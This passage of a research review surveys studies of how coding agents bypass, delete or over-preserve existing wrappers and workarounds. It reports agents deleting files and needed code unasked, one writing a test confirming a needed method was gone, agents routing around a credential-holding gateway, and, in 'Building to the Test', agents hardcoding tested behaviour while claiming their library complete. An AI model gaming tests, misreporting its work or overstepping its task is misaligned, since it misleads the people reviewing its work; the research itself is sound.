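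Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing and Mitigating Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Build Systems*, did a similar check on files for Maven, a tool that builds Java programs. They studied 500 comments admitting technical debt, from 291 projects. Of these, 41% arose from the limits of an outside library, and 22% documented a workaround. Only 90 comments contained a link or issue number that the researchers could follow, and ten of the 104 links led to a missing page. Twenty-seven comments pointed to a problem that had since been fixed. Developers had already removed ten of these and were trying to deal with another, which left 16 in place.

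The researchers then asked the projects to clean up the 16, which tested whether the workarounds and other debt were obsolete. Developers resolved eight, and one developer also found and removed two more of the same kind. Developers rejected three requests. One said that a plugin needed an upgrade before the line could be removed, another said that the project supported several versions and still needed the code, and the third did not accept that there was any technical debt. The rest remained unresolved. So even though the upstream issues were closed, the projects still needed at least two of the 16.

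A closed issue may not mean the fault is gone. Flink's developers eventually marked the issue behind Beam's cache call as resolved, but Yan and colleagues found no related change in Flink's code. An agent that follows a link in a comment should check whether the fault was fixed, in which version, and whether the project still supports older versions.

The data support checking workarounds with comments like these before deleting them. If 75% of workarounds with an on-hold comment are live, deleting one without checking would cost 37,500 on average in the earlier example, compared with 2,000 for keeping it. Checking whether it is live would be worthwhile if it cost less than 500, and following a link usually takes a few minutes. The 75% is only a rough guide, because some on-hold comments concern unfinished features rather than protection against a failure.

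### Comments that disappear by accident

In *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018) tested whether the removal of a comment is evidence that somebody solved the problem, using 1,691 removed comments from five Java projects. They excluded comments that developers had only moved or reworded, and checked what happened to the method (a function belonging to a class) that each comment described. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

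| Project | Comments removed | Whole class or method deleted | Method unchanged | Method changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 638 | 26% | 17% | 57% |
| Gerrit | 71 | 32% | 4% | 63% |
| Hadoop | 237 | 43% | 5% | 51% |
| Log4j | 63 | 60% | 2% | 38% |
| Tomcat | 682 | 60% | 7% | 33% |
| All five | 1,691 | 44% | 10% | 46% |

The researchers regard the deletion of a whole class or method as largely accidental removal, meaning that nobody set out to deal with the debt. To support this, they compared the comments with the commit messages and found that only about 8% of all removals had a message that acknowledged the debt in some way. This is probably an underestimate, because they read only messages that shared enough words with the comment, and a developer may have dealt with the problem but described it differently.

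The counts do not show whether a deletion removed a whole feature or replaced an old class with a new one that does the same job. A project that drops a feature no longer needs the workarounds inside it, so it is right to delete them too. But when a new class replaces an old one, the protection may be lost along with the comment, and the old fault can return.

In the 176 cases where the method stayed the same, developers removed only the comment. Sometimes this was correct, as with a Tomcat comment asking for a feature that the developers appear to have added in an earlier change. But when a developer deletes a comment because it looks old and leaves the workaround in place, the workaround is no longer documented.

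Developers also removed workarounds on purpose. Among 106 comment removals that involved relevant changes to conditions and loops, the most common change was deleting the code entirely (29 cases), mainly when the comment described a workaround. The number of removed comments therefore doesn't show how many problems ended, because it includes deliberate clean-up, accidental removals, and cases where the code still runs without its explanation.

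### Layers that nobody documented

These samples include only workarounds that somebody had documented. Yan and colleagues relied on a label in an issue tracker, and Ding and colleagues on bug reports that mentioned a workaround. He and Zhong searched commit messages, and the studies of technical debt searched comments. A retry loop with no comment, no issue number and the commit message "update client" would not appear in any of them. The studies therefore can't be used to estimate what share of undocumented workarounds still guard against an existing problem, which is the number an agent needs when it finds one.

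Undocumented workarounds could be much less likely than documented ones to guard against a problem that still exists, even if the problems disappear at the same rate. Suppose a team adds ten documented and ten undocumented workarounds every year, and each problem disappears after three years. The team removes each documented workaround a year later, because someone can read in the comment what to check, but never removes the undocumented ones. After ten years, 30 of the 40 documented workarounds left in the code (75%) still guard against an existing problem, compared with 30 of the 100 undocumented ones (30%).

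The difference could also go in the other direction. Programmers write on-hold comments about things they expect to end, so they may see no reason to mark a layer that guards against a permanent problem, such as an unreliable network connection. Much of the data also comes from before coding agents were common, so it may not reflect the layers that agents add without being asked.

A team could estimate the figure for its own code by thoroughly investigating a random sample of undocumented layers. A small sample could be enough to show that free deletion is a mistake. If 6 out of 30 layers were live, the true share of live layers would almost certainly be well above 4%. Showing that free deletion is safe would take a larger sample. If all 30 were dead, the true share could still be as high as about 10%, and the team would need roughly 75 dead layers in a row to be 95% confident that it was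 below 4%. At 500 per investigation, that would cost 37,500.

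## Whether agents bypass, delete or over-preserve existing layers

How much harm agents do to in-house layers depends on how many of those layers are live and on what an agent does when it encounters one. Researchers have measured agents' behaviour far more often than they have counted live layers, but almost always on ordinary code rather than on wrappers or workarounds written after a failure. Agents frequently write new code that ignores what the project already has. They delete existing code less readily, unless the request seems to invite cleanup. Otherwise, they tend to leave old code in place and build around it.

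### New code that ignores existing functions

The most detailed evidence on bypassing comes from RepoReuse, the benchmark that Ma and colleagues built for *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* It has 75 tasks in five established Python libraries, including the plotting library seaborn. Each task is a chain of five requests, each for a new file containing three functions. A model wrote every request around particular functions deep inside the library and wrote a reference solution that calls them. The request describes what the new code should do but never names those functions, so the agent has to find them. From the second request on, the reference solution also builds on functions from earlier requests. The request does list these, with their inputs, outputs and behaviour, and encourages the agent to reuse them. Each request starts a new session, but the agent's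 earlier files stay in the project.

The reuse rate is the share of functions called by the reference solution that the agent's code also calls. Recall is the share of those same functions for which the agent read at least one line during that turn. Low recall means the agent isn't looking at the existing functions, while high recall with low reuse means it saw them and wrote its own versions anyway.

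Ma and colleagues ran four models in two harnesses: mini-SWE-agent, where the model can only run shell commands, and OpenCode, which has separate tools for reading, searching and editing. Each cell in the table gives the mini-SWE-agent result first, then the OpenCode result.

| Model | Library functions read | Library functions reused | Own earlier functions reused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 61.4% / 61.4% | 68.8% / 75.7% | 84.2% / 86.4% |
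| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.7% / 42.3% | 62.8% / 61.6% | 71.1% / 67.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 47.2% / 51.5% | 55.3% / 56.1% | 71.7% / 73.7% |
| Qwen3.7-plus | 36.2% / 35.1% | 48.9% / 50.5% | 67.7% / 67.8% |

Agents read at least 98.9% of their own earlier functions in every combination, yet left between 14% and 33% of them unused. In one seaborn task, DeepSeek-v4.1-flash wrote a function that centres a column of numbers within categories. The next request listed that function, and the agent read all of it but then rewrote the same logic from scratch. The new code passed all ten tests, but its file was 262 lines long, compared with 68 for the reference solution.

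Agents also read less of the library as a chain went on, from an average of 83.6% of the relevant functions on the first turn to 35.4% on the last. Yet their reuse of library functions, averaged over the eight combinations, fell only from 64.5% to 61.2%. By the end, agents were calling many functions they had not opened that turn, probably because they had seen the calls in their own earlier files. That is fine for most wrappers, since an agent can call `fetch_orders` without knowing how it retries. The wrappers at risk are those the agent has neither read nor seen in use. Reuse of the agents' own functions fell further, from 83.9% on the second turn to 69.1% on the last.

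The share of chains containing duplicated logic rose from 13.8% to 50.8%, while the share of tests that passed barely changed. A function counts as duplicated if the new code does not call it but calls at least 80% of the functions that it calls. The rise is consistent with agents duplicating logic at a steady rate and nobody removing the copies, which would still make the code harder to maintain. A chain stays in the count once it contains a single copy, so if every turn carried the same 13.8% risk as the first, about 52% of chains would contain a copy after five turns.

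In a further experiment, Ma and colleagues varied what the request told the agent about its earlier work, using OpenCode with Qwen3.7-plus:

| What the request included | Own earlier functions reused | Chains with duplicated logic by the last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier turns | 30.0% | 89.3% |
| A list of the functions, with inputs, outputs and behaviour | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| The full source code of earlier files | 29.2% | 94.7% |

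A short list more than doubled reuse, while the full source made no difference. Wording may explain part of the gap. All three versions told the agent to find and reuse existing modules where that made sense, but only the list came with a sentence encouraging it to reuse those particular functions. With the list, however, the agent opened about half as many files as it did with no information (13.5 per turn against 27.7) and reused fewer of the library's functions (50.5% against 58.9%). A team that lists its most important wrappers in a context file may therefore make agents slightly less likely to find the others.

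RepoReuse indicates how often agents overlook existing code, but not how they treat protective layers. Its targets are ordinary functions, such as ones that assign colours to categories. Bypassing one left a duplicate but caused no failure, whereas an agent that rewrites a wrapper might leave out the retries. RepoReuse also removed the Git history and test files so that agents couldn't look up the answers. In a real project, an agent might learn from these that a wrapper exists and which incident led to it.

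Agents sometimes bypass a layer partly because of flaws in the layer itself. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (2026), some agents wrote libraries and others had to build programs with them. Of 13,562 lines that the second group rebuilt, 41% repeated something that was already in the library but was hidden or wrong. In a separate check of 810 unnecessarily long solutions, 64% of the excess came from functions that nearly fitted but couldn't be adapted, or that took too much code to use, and only 14% came from missing functions. If agents keep bypassing a wrapper, it may lack an option that the new code needs.

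### A gateway that agents kept going around

Antradar's *Why AI Keeps Rebuilding What You Remove* (2026) describes coding agents repeatedly bypassing one software firm's in-house layer. The team had built a prototype in Next.js, a web application framework, and to save time had let it call the database and some outside services directly. They later moved those calls behind a single API gateway, which was meant to hold the credentials and define what each operation meant. Agents kept restoring database connections the team had removed and rerouting code around the gateway. They seemed to understand the gateway's purpose when discussing it, but ignored it when they had a feature to finish.

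Antradar does not name the agents or say how often this happened. It says this happened because the rest of the repository still looked like an application that had its own database, with types generated from the database's tables, environment variables for the providers, and tests that assumed local storage. An agent reading all this would take a missing database call for an unfinished feature. The firm did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that agents tend to copy the convention of the existing code. If the explanation is right, a wrapper is most at risk just after a team introduces it, when most of the surrounding code still does things the old way.

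### Breaking what already works

For evidence of agents deleting or damaging existing code, researchers have turned to pull requests, the proposed changes that developers review before merging them. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, compared 7,191 pull requests by agents (Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and OpenAI Codex) with 1,402 by people, all in Python projects. Their tool looked for edits that could break code elsewhere, such as removing a function or changing its parameters. The table gives the share of edited files that contained at least one:

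| Kind of change | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Performance | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chores (routine upkeep) | 9.35% | 4.95% |
| All of these | 3.45% | 7.40% |

Agents did better than people overall, but worse at refactoring and chores, the tasks most likely to involve an old wrapper. The measure is rough, because it counts changes to functions that nobody calls and misses changes that leave a function's signature intact. If an agent deleted Beam's call to clear Jackson's cache, the tool would not detect it, because `close()` would keep its name and parameters.

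Reviewers may not know to look for such a change. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) found that 36.6% of agents' refactorings were in commits whose messages did not mention refactoring. A reviewer of a commit called "add streaming source" has no particular reason to check whether the shutdown code still does everything it did before.

*Humans Integrate, Agents Fix* (2026) looked at pull requests that refer back to one written by an agent. The purpose was to fix, revert or retire the earlier change in 68% of references made by agents and 41% of those made by people. These are shares of the references, so they don't show what proportion of agents' changes went wrong. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that later modifications to agents' code, unlike those to people's code, more often correct it than adapt it. A revert doesn't necessarily mean that the agent had deleted something. Luo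 and colleagues cite a study in which overengineering was a leading reason for reverting agents' code.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested coding agents on 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request began a new conversation with the code left by the previous one, and hidden tests checked the new request and the earlier ones. The ten models were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3. In 23% (Opus 5.5) to 43% (Kimi K3) of attempts at a chain, the agent broke a previously passing test while working on a later request. If that risk were spread evenly over a chain, it would be about 1% to 3% per request.

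Most of the broken tests covered the agent's own earlier work, which it no longer remembered, and the tests do not show whether a failure came from a deleted safeguard or some other mistake. The experiment does show that agents rarely notice what they have broken. Only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed passed again before the end of the chain. Models asked to judge whether a finished implementation was correct were right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

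### When the request invites deletion

How readily an agent deletes code depends a great deal on its task. *SWE-Misbehavior* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) recorded how often agents removed files without being asked, using GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen-Coder-30B in two open-source harnesses, smolagents and OpenHands. Unrequested removals occurred in at most 0.5% of runs where the task was to write a function, but in between 8% and 24% where it was to delete a file or move a function from one file to another. These models are now old, and newer ones may be more careful.

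Newer models still delete code when asked to fix problems. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) gave Claude Code 25 pull requests, each adding a small feature with at least one planted violation of a project rule, and asked it to review the changes and fix any problems they introduced. The models sometimes removed the violation by deleting newly added code, usually a whole file. Haiku 4.5 did this in 13 of 125 runs, Sonnet 5.5 in 31 and Fable 5.1 in 44. Fable also deleted the feature in 5 of 25 runs on five other pull requests that had nothing wrong with them.

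In each case the code had just been added, so deleting it was less reckless than deleting an old wrapper. Another of Wynter's results is closer to the old-wrapper case. In two of the Python pull requests, a validator in the new code broke the rule about which parts of the program could import which. In 21 runs that an automatic scorer had passed as repaired, the agent had kept the file but removed behaviour that the pull request had added, for example by deleting the validator without replacing it. The code then obeyed the rule but no longer checked its input.

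The agents could usually have avoided these removals. When a commercial checker showed them where the violation was and also reported any deleted file as a problem, the number of removals was 7, 2 and 0, compared with 19, 29 and 17 when it didn't report deletions. Wynter's company sells the checker, but this comparison is between two settings of the same product, and a team could write its own test for deleted files.

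In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could remove code that should be deleted. They took code that the developers of 34 Python projects had removed and put it back into newer versions, keeping the cases where this made tests fail. Some of this code was left over from obsolete shims. For example, when Jedi, a code-completion library, dropped support for Python 2, its developers deleted a function that converted text for Python 2 and the two lines that called it. The agents had to find and remove such leftovers without damaging anything the current version needed. They had no version history because the researchers had replaced it with a single commit.

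| Model | Tasks fully solved (of 200) | Obsolete lines deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23.0% | 76.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.5% | 71.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 17.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.5% | 70.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 13.5% | 65.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.5% | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 1.0% | 14.3% |

Most models deleted most of the obsolete code but still failed most of the tasks, because a task counted as solved only if every test passed. They also deleted code that was still in use. In 113 of the tasks, some tests were passing at the start, and the models broke at least one of those tests in 115 of 791 runs on these tasks, or about 15%. In 72 of those 115 runs, the agent also got a failing test to pass, so repairing one part of the program did not guarantee that the rest still worked. Kimi K3 deleted a method that one project still needed, then wrote a passing test to confirm that the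 method was gone.

The researchers then replaced the cleanup instruction in 40 of the tasks with a general request to repair the failing functionality. The share of obsolete lines deleted fell from 69.5% to 37.2% for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 69.7% to 32.7% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and from 50.0% to 21.8% for Qwen3.8-27B. Their scores for getting failing tests to pass changed much less. Without the cleanup instruction, the agents left most of the old code in place even though it was causing failures. They would have even less reason to remove a dead layer that runs without causing problems.

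### Old code kept behind a guard

When a change requires removing code but the request does not say so, agents often add a condition instead. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) calls this deletion avoidance. It compares developers' fixes for real GitHub issues with patches by GLM-4.6, GPT-5, Kimi-K2, Opus 4.5 and Salesforce's SAGE. On the 197 issues that all five solved, the models' patches omitted 28% to 35% of the developers' deletions.

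Of the patches that passed the tests, 29.0% kept the logic the developer had removed and routed the program around it. In the most common version, a new condition handles the case in the bug report and the old code still handles everything else. The tests seldom detect this. On 34 issues, four newer models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) had a success rate of 63.2% on the original tests and 41.9% when a check that the old code was gone was added.

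Ebrahimi and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the old path is not always wrong. SciPy's developers did much the same when they kept a lock for users of old NumPy versions and let everyone else skip it. But they knew who still needed the lock, and they wrote the version number into the condition. When an agent adds a guard because it is unsure, it in effect creates a new unexplained layer, and the next reader can't tell whether both paths are needed.

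A developer who blogs as mdproctor describes Claude preserving old code unnecessarily on CaseHub, a platform with no end users. Claude wrote a wrapper class to avoid breaking a caller, and a shim to preserve an old interface. Both worked, but nobody outside the project depended on what they protected, so changing the callers would have been simpler. An instruction never to add workarounds had no effect once Claude was looking at twelve places that called the old code. Claude did better when told that the platform had no end users, that breaking changes would therefore affect nobody outside the project, and that it should stop and ask whether the design was right before proposing a wrapper. This is one person's impression, without counts, but it supports writing down the reason for a rule along with the rule, so that an agent has grounds for leaving out a shim that would protect nobody.

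Agents also make the opposite mistake of leaving out a compatibility layer that later code needs. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a case in which Claude Code, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3. The library's developers had done this with a small shim, an alias that covered the whole module. The agent's version passed the tests it had at the time but did not define the same names for the whole module. Code that the developers wrote later relied on the alias. When that code was added to the agent's version and the agent received an unrelated request, 8 of 10 tests failed because the names did not exist. The same agent completed the request on the developers' version. Later code can depend on a compatibility layer that looks excessive today, and the agent on CaseHub could avoid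 one only because somebody had told it about the users.

Over many rounds, reluctance to remove code would make a program harder to follow, and the programs that agents wrote in SlopCodeBench did become harder to follow. In one problem, for example, Orlanski and colleagues asked for a code-search tool, then added languages and types of rule in later rounds. In one solution, a single function grew to 117 lines, with a branch for each type of rule. Across all problems, the share of lines that agents changed in a round fell from 97.4% in early rounds to 29.5% in late ones. Some of that fall is inevitable, since the same edit is a smaller part of a larger program. But agents ought sometimes to make a large rewrite when the old design no longer fits. The average cost of a round was also rising, so the agents were not simply doing less work.

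The 15 models came from Anthropic (Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6), OpenAI (GPT-5.2 Codex, 5.3 Codex, 5.3 Spark, 5.4, 5.4 Mini and 5.5), Cursor (Composer 2), Zhipu (GLM 5.1), Moonshot (Kimi K2.5 and K2.6) and MiniMax (M2.7). Newer models did not always write cleaner code. The share of a program's complexity that sat in functions that were already too complex was 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex and 49% for GPT-5.5, but 70% for Opus 4.5 and 76% for Opus 4.7. The agents wrote all the code themselves, so the study shows how they build on their own leftovers, which is the complaint of *Chesterton's Thicket*. It provides little evidence of how they treat a team's old wrappers.

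### Why agents misread layers

One well-supported cause is that agents don't look at the existing code. In RepoReuse, agents were more likely to use a function if they had read it, and the model-harness combinations that read more of the library also used more of it. But knowing where to look is often not enough. When Yuan and colleagues told agents which files contained obsolete code, GPT-6.1 Sol's solve rate rose from 15.0% to 27.5%, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 20.0% to 17.5%, a difference of one task in 40.

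Agents also read code and then fail to act on it. They rewrote functions of their own that they had just read. In the comparison with developers' fixes, models edited the right file for more than 92% of the lines that developers had deleted, but removed the line in only about half of the cases. Ebrahimi and colleagues gave 200 deletion-only tasks to GPT-5.6 Sol and marked the lines to remove. The model still failed 19.5% of them, this time mostly because it deleted too much or added code.

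RepoClean's agents deleted far less when the request didn't mention cleaning up, even though the code and the time limit were the same. A user who asks an agent to "tidy up while you're there" therefore raises the risk of deletion for every nearby layer, live or dead.

In one small experiment, access to tests could also draw an agent away from a layer. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot agent, running on either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild a table component as a reusable library. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run 222 hidden tests while it worked and see which failed. The tests acted on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library.

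In 7 of those 12 runs, the agent put some of the tested behaviour directly into the page, and the corresponding part of the library was either missing or unused. GPT-5.5 did this in five of its six runs and Opus 4.7 in two. The researchers replaced the unused parts with empty code to confirm that they did nothing, and the scores stayed the same. In one run where the page did use the library, the same replacement made 12 of 29 column-resizing tests fail.

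The score was near-perfect in all 7 runs, and some agents reported that their library was complete. Six of the 12 runs included a warning to treat the tests as an aid and not as the goal. GPT-5.5 received that warning in three runs and bypassed its library in two of them. Without access to the tests, the agents wrote real but incomplete libraries. However, they built no demonstration page in those runs and so had no page in which to bypass the library, which makes the contrast slightly weaker than it looks.

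That experiment concerns tests that an agent can run during a task. Many people suspect more broadly that training rewards models for passing tests and so teaches them to ignore whatever the tests don't cover. The experiment is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, and *Building to the Test* leaves open whether the tendency comes from training. The evidence that training affects deletion is somewhat better. Ebrahimi and colleagues added 12,800 examples of deletion to a small model's training data, less than 1% of the total, and the rate at which it avoided deletion fell by 13.9 percentage points. A shortage of such examples may also explain why larger models avoid deletion, but nobody has shown this.

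mdproctor's explanation for the unnecessary shims is also about training. Most of the code that Claude learned from had users whom a breaking change would hurt, so it protects interfaces by reflex. That is plausible, and it would explain why a fact about this particular project worked better than a prohibition. It remains a guess from outside.

Agents may call a public library directly, rather than through a wrapper, because they have seen thousands of examples of that library and none of the team's own code. This seems the most natural explanation for wrappers, but it is the least tested, and none of these experiments compares how agents use public libraries and in-house code. RepoReuse gives some reason to doubt it, because its functions belong to well-known libraries that the models had probably seen in training, and agents still failed to use between 24% and 51% of them. But those were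 obscure internal functions, not the popular ones that an agent might call by habit. To test the explanation, researchers would have to offer agents the same function under a public name and under an in-house one, and count how often they call each.

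## Whether an agent can recover a reason nobody wrote down

An agent may find no comment, issue number or commit message that explains why a wrapper exists. It then has to infer the reason from the code and whatever else it can access. Programmers have long had the same problem, and researchers have studied how often they solve it.

### How often people find out

LaToza, Venolia and DeLine (2006), in *Maintaining Mental Models*, asked software developers at Microsoft to rate 19 possible problems in their work. The most common serious problem was understanding the rationale behind a piece of code, which 66% reported. Only 17% said they had serious problems understanding code they had written themselves a while ago. Asked about rationale in more detail, 82% said it took a lot of effort to find out why code was written the way it was, and 73% said the same about finding out whether it was a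 temporary workaround.

In *Hard-to-Answer Questions about Code*, LaToza and Myers later asked 179 Microsoft developers which hard questions about code they had recently faced. Rationale was again the largest category, with 42 reports. In nine of them, the developer wanted to know whether something was intentional, accidental or a hack.

Both studies rely on what developers remember. In *Information Needs in Collocated Software Development Teams* (Ko, DeLine and Venolia, 2007), observers sat with 17 developers for about 90 minutes each and noted what they tried to find out. *The Next IDE* (Venolia, 2010) reports that the developers looked for the reason behind an implementation 18 times. They found it five times, put the search off seven times and gave up once, and the other five searches were unfinished when the observer left. Some of the postponed searches may have succeeded later.

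The developers did much better when they asked what a piece of code was for, finding an answer in nine of twelve searches. They meant its present role, such as whether other teams could use an interface and whether anybody still maintained it. An agent should likewise find it easier to learn what a layer does now than why somebody added it. The developers also found an answer every time they asked what a change would affect, but Ko and colleagues did not check whether those answers were right.

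A more recent study is less discouraging. In *Developers' Need for the Rationale of Code Commits*, Al Safwan, Elarnaoty and Servant interviewed 20 developers and surveyed others. They found that 56% of participants needed the reason behind a commit several times a week or more, and only 11% said they rarely or almost never found it. A typical search took less than ten minutes for 55% of them, but in hard cases 46% spent more than half an hour. These are the developers' own estimates, and many of them could ask a colleague. One said the time needed in hard cases depended on how quickly the other person replied.

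Colleagues matter because developers seldom write down the reasons behind code. LaToza and colleagues describe a developer who can't find a reason in the code, asks a colleague, and goes back to work without recording the answer. Adding a comment meant checking the file out, editing it and perhaps going through a review. Some developers also felt that what they had learned was not authoritative enough to add to the code, or that a comment under their name would make them look like the expert. The next person then has to repeat the search, and an agent that keeps no memory between sessions has to repeat searches it has already done.

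### An agent that practises on existing code

In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to have an agent learn a project's unwritten rules by writing code for it. They tested on KoCo-Bench, a set of programming tasks from 25 real projects in specialised areas such as reinforcement learning and document search. The harness OpenHands, running the model DeepSeek-V3.2, passed 19.1% of the tasks. When the researchers gave it the source code of everything the correct solution depended on, it still passed only about 23%, a relative gain of 19.9%, so finding the right code was not the main obstacle. Adding the agent's own summaries of that code brought a further relative gain of only 4.8%.

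In one task, the agent had to write a function that sets up a document-search system. Such a system turns each piece of text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and compares the user's query with the stored pieces. In simplified form, the two versions differed like this:

```python
# The agent's version
vectors = embed(chunks)

# The project's version
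vectors = embed([template.format(text=c) for c in chunks])
```

The project puts every query into a template before embedding it, and stored text must go into the same template or the two sets of embeddings no longer match well. The agent called the project's embedding wrapper as its interface required but left out the template. It also failed to register its language model with a shared router, where other parts of the program look up which model to use and silently fall back on a default if none is registered. The agent's function ran without an error but failed every test. So an agent can use an in-house wrapper, as its team would want, and still break a convention shared by the code that uses it.

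Jiang and colleagues found no sign in the agent's log that it suspected it was missing something. They argue that agents typically don't notice when they lack such knowledge, and so don't search for it. Their evidence is thin, since it consists of this one case and a general description of their other failures, but their claim is consistent with Cuadron and Gupta's finding that models were little better than chance at judging finished code.

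Their method, PRAXIS, has the agent practise before it gets any real tasks:

1. The system picks functions that contain project-specific rules, that many others call, or that call many others. It hides the body of each one, and a model writes a description of the function and a set of test inputs.
2. The agent writes its own version from the description. The system runs both versions on the same inputs and reports any differences, and the agent gets up to three rounds of corrections. If it still fails, it gets to see the original.
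3. The agent turns the differences into short lessons. Each lesson has a rule, the situation in which it applies, the evidence for it and a confidence score.
4. The system attaches each lesson to its function in a dependency graph, which records which functions call each other or use each other's data. It copies the lesson to connected functions if a model judges it relevant there.

When the agent later reads or edits one of these functions during a real task, the harness automatically adds the lessons to the tool's output. The test did not require the agent to write any of the practice functions.

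| Set-up, all with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| OpenHands alone | 19.1% |
| OpenCollab, the best of the other systems | 27.5% |
| OpenHands with PRAXIS | 32.1% |
| The same, with lessons taken from reading the code instead of practice | 27.5% |
| The same, with lessons retrieved by text similarity instead of attached to functions | 28.2% |

These percentages fit a total of 131 tasks, of which OpenHands alone passed 25 and PRAXIS passed 42. The version of PRAXIS that only read the code passed 36, so reading accounts for 11 of the 17 extra tasks and practice for the other six. Jiang and colleagues say the loss of those six confirms that an agent cannot recover this knowledge by analysing source code directly. From their figures, however, it seems that an agent can recover much of it that way, if it is prompted to look and then shown the lesson at the right moment.

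The benefit also varied a lot between models. In OpenHands, the pass rate rose from 16.0% to 42.7% with GPT-5.5, but only from 26.0% to 27.5%, a difference of two tasks, with Qwen3.6-Plus. On a separate set of bug-fixing tasks in scientific software, PRAXIS raised the share of bugs fixed from 27.2% to 31.2%.

Two engineers rated a sample of 75 lessons, giving an average of 4.28 out of 5 for truthfulness but 3.62 for how well a reader could trace a lesson to its evidence. If that link is weak, anyone deciding whether to delete a layer would find it hard to check whether the lesson still holds.

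### Was the knowledge ever tacit?

Jiang and colleagues' agent learned each lesson by comparing its work with code in the repository, and sometimes by reading the answer. What it learned therefore cannot have existed only in developers' minds, although Jiang and colleagues call it tacit knowledge and say that it does.

Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, separates tacit context from implicit context, which somebody could in principle infer from other information. The template rule is implicit by this definition, because an agent that read the query-handling code would see the template there and could work out that the stored text needed it too.

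The choice of word matters because it hides a limit of the method. Practice of this kind can reveal how code behaves, even where nobody documented it, but not necessarily why. Suppose PRAXIS chose `fetch_orders` as a practice function. The test inputs have to run more than 80% of the function's lines, so they would probably include a dropped connection. An agent that left out the retry would get a different result from the original and write a lesson about it. It would then know that the function retries, but not that a particular service once dropped connections, or whether it still does. If the service has since become reliable, later agents will learn from the lesson to keep a retry that is no longer needed.

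The agent would probably learn nothing from using the method on Beam's call to clear Jackson's cache, because a single run of `close()` looks the same with or without the call.

Shaw reports a similar limit in research on software architecture. In several papers at a 2026 conference, researchers used AI to reconstruct a system's design from its code. They largely recovered its modules and dependencies but largely failed to recover the ideas behind that structure.

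A bug-finding experiment gives some idea of what people learn from using software but can't easily see in its code. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 projects fixed in the 18 months after the start of 2025, then had agents audit the code from the start of that period without its version history. The best run found 20.8% of those bugs. A panel of models confirmed as real bugs 84% of the agents' findings that matched no maintainer's fix. The agents found a different mix of bugs than the maintainers fixed. Local mistakes such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes, while incomplete handling of inputs made up 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes.

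Paina and colleagues suggest that maintainers tend to fix what visibly fails when people run the software. If so, an agent that imagines what could go wrong by reading a program will often think of different failures from those its wrappers and workarounds were written to prevent. The fact that an agent would never have thought of a failure is therefore poor evidence that the guard against it is useless.

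### What the state of a project says about its owners' wishes

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) makes a theoretical argument that a robot can learn what people want without being told, because the people living in a place have already arranged it to suit themselves before the robot starts work there. In its example, Alice asks a robot to go to the purple door in a room with a vase in the middle, and forgets to add that it should not break the vase. Alice has been walking around this room for some time and the vase is still whole. Somebody who did not care about vases would probably have knocked it over by now, so the robot can infer that she does.

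To make this precise, they describe Alice's wishes by a set of weights, θ, on features of the world, such as a negative weight on broken vases. A history, τ, is one possible sequence of situations and actions, and s₀ is the situation the robot finds when it starts. The robot did not see what happened before, so it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led there:

```text
p(s₀ | θ) = sum of p(τ | θ) over every history τ that ends in s₀

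θ* = the θ for which p(s₀ | θ) is highest
```

The probability of one history is the probability of its starting situation, multiplied at each step by the probability that a person with these weights would take that action and the probability that the action would lead to the next situation. The model assumes that she chooses almost at random between actions that are about equally good for her, but nearly always takes one that is much better than the rest. The best estimate of her wishes, θ*, is the set of weights that makes the present situation most likely.

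The researchers tested this in small simulated rooms against rules that penalise the robot for changing things, a comparison useful for thinking about agents that preserve too much. In one room, a toy train needs a new battery from time to time. Alice wants the train to keep running, but she asks the robot only to go to a door. Under the rules against change, using up a battery counted as damage, so the robot let the train stop. The robot that inferred Alice's wishes saw that one battery had already been used and the train was still running, and it supplied the next battery.

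In a software project, the code is the situation the agent finds, and a wrapper that has survived for years corresponds to the vase. By the same argument, the agent has some reason to keep the wrapper even without knowing what it is for. The strength of that reason depends on the argument's assumptions, which Shah and colleagues themselves call unrealistic.

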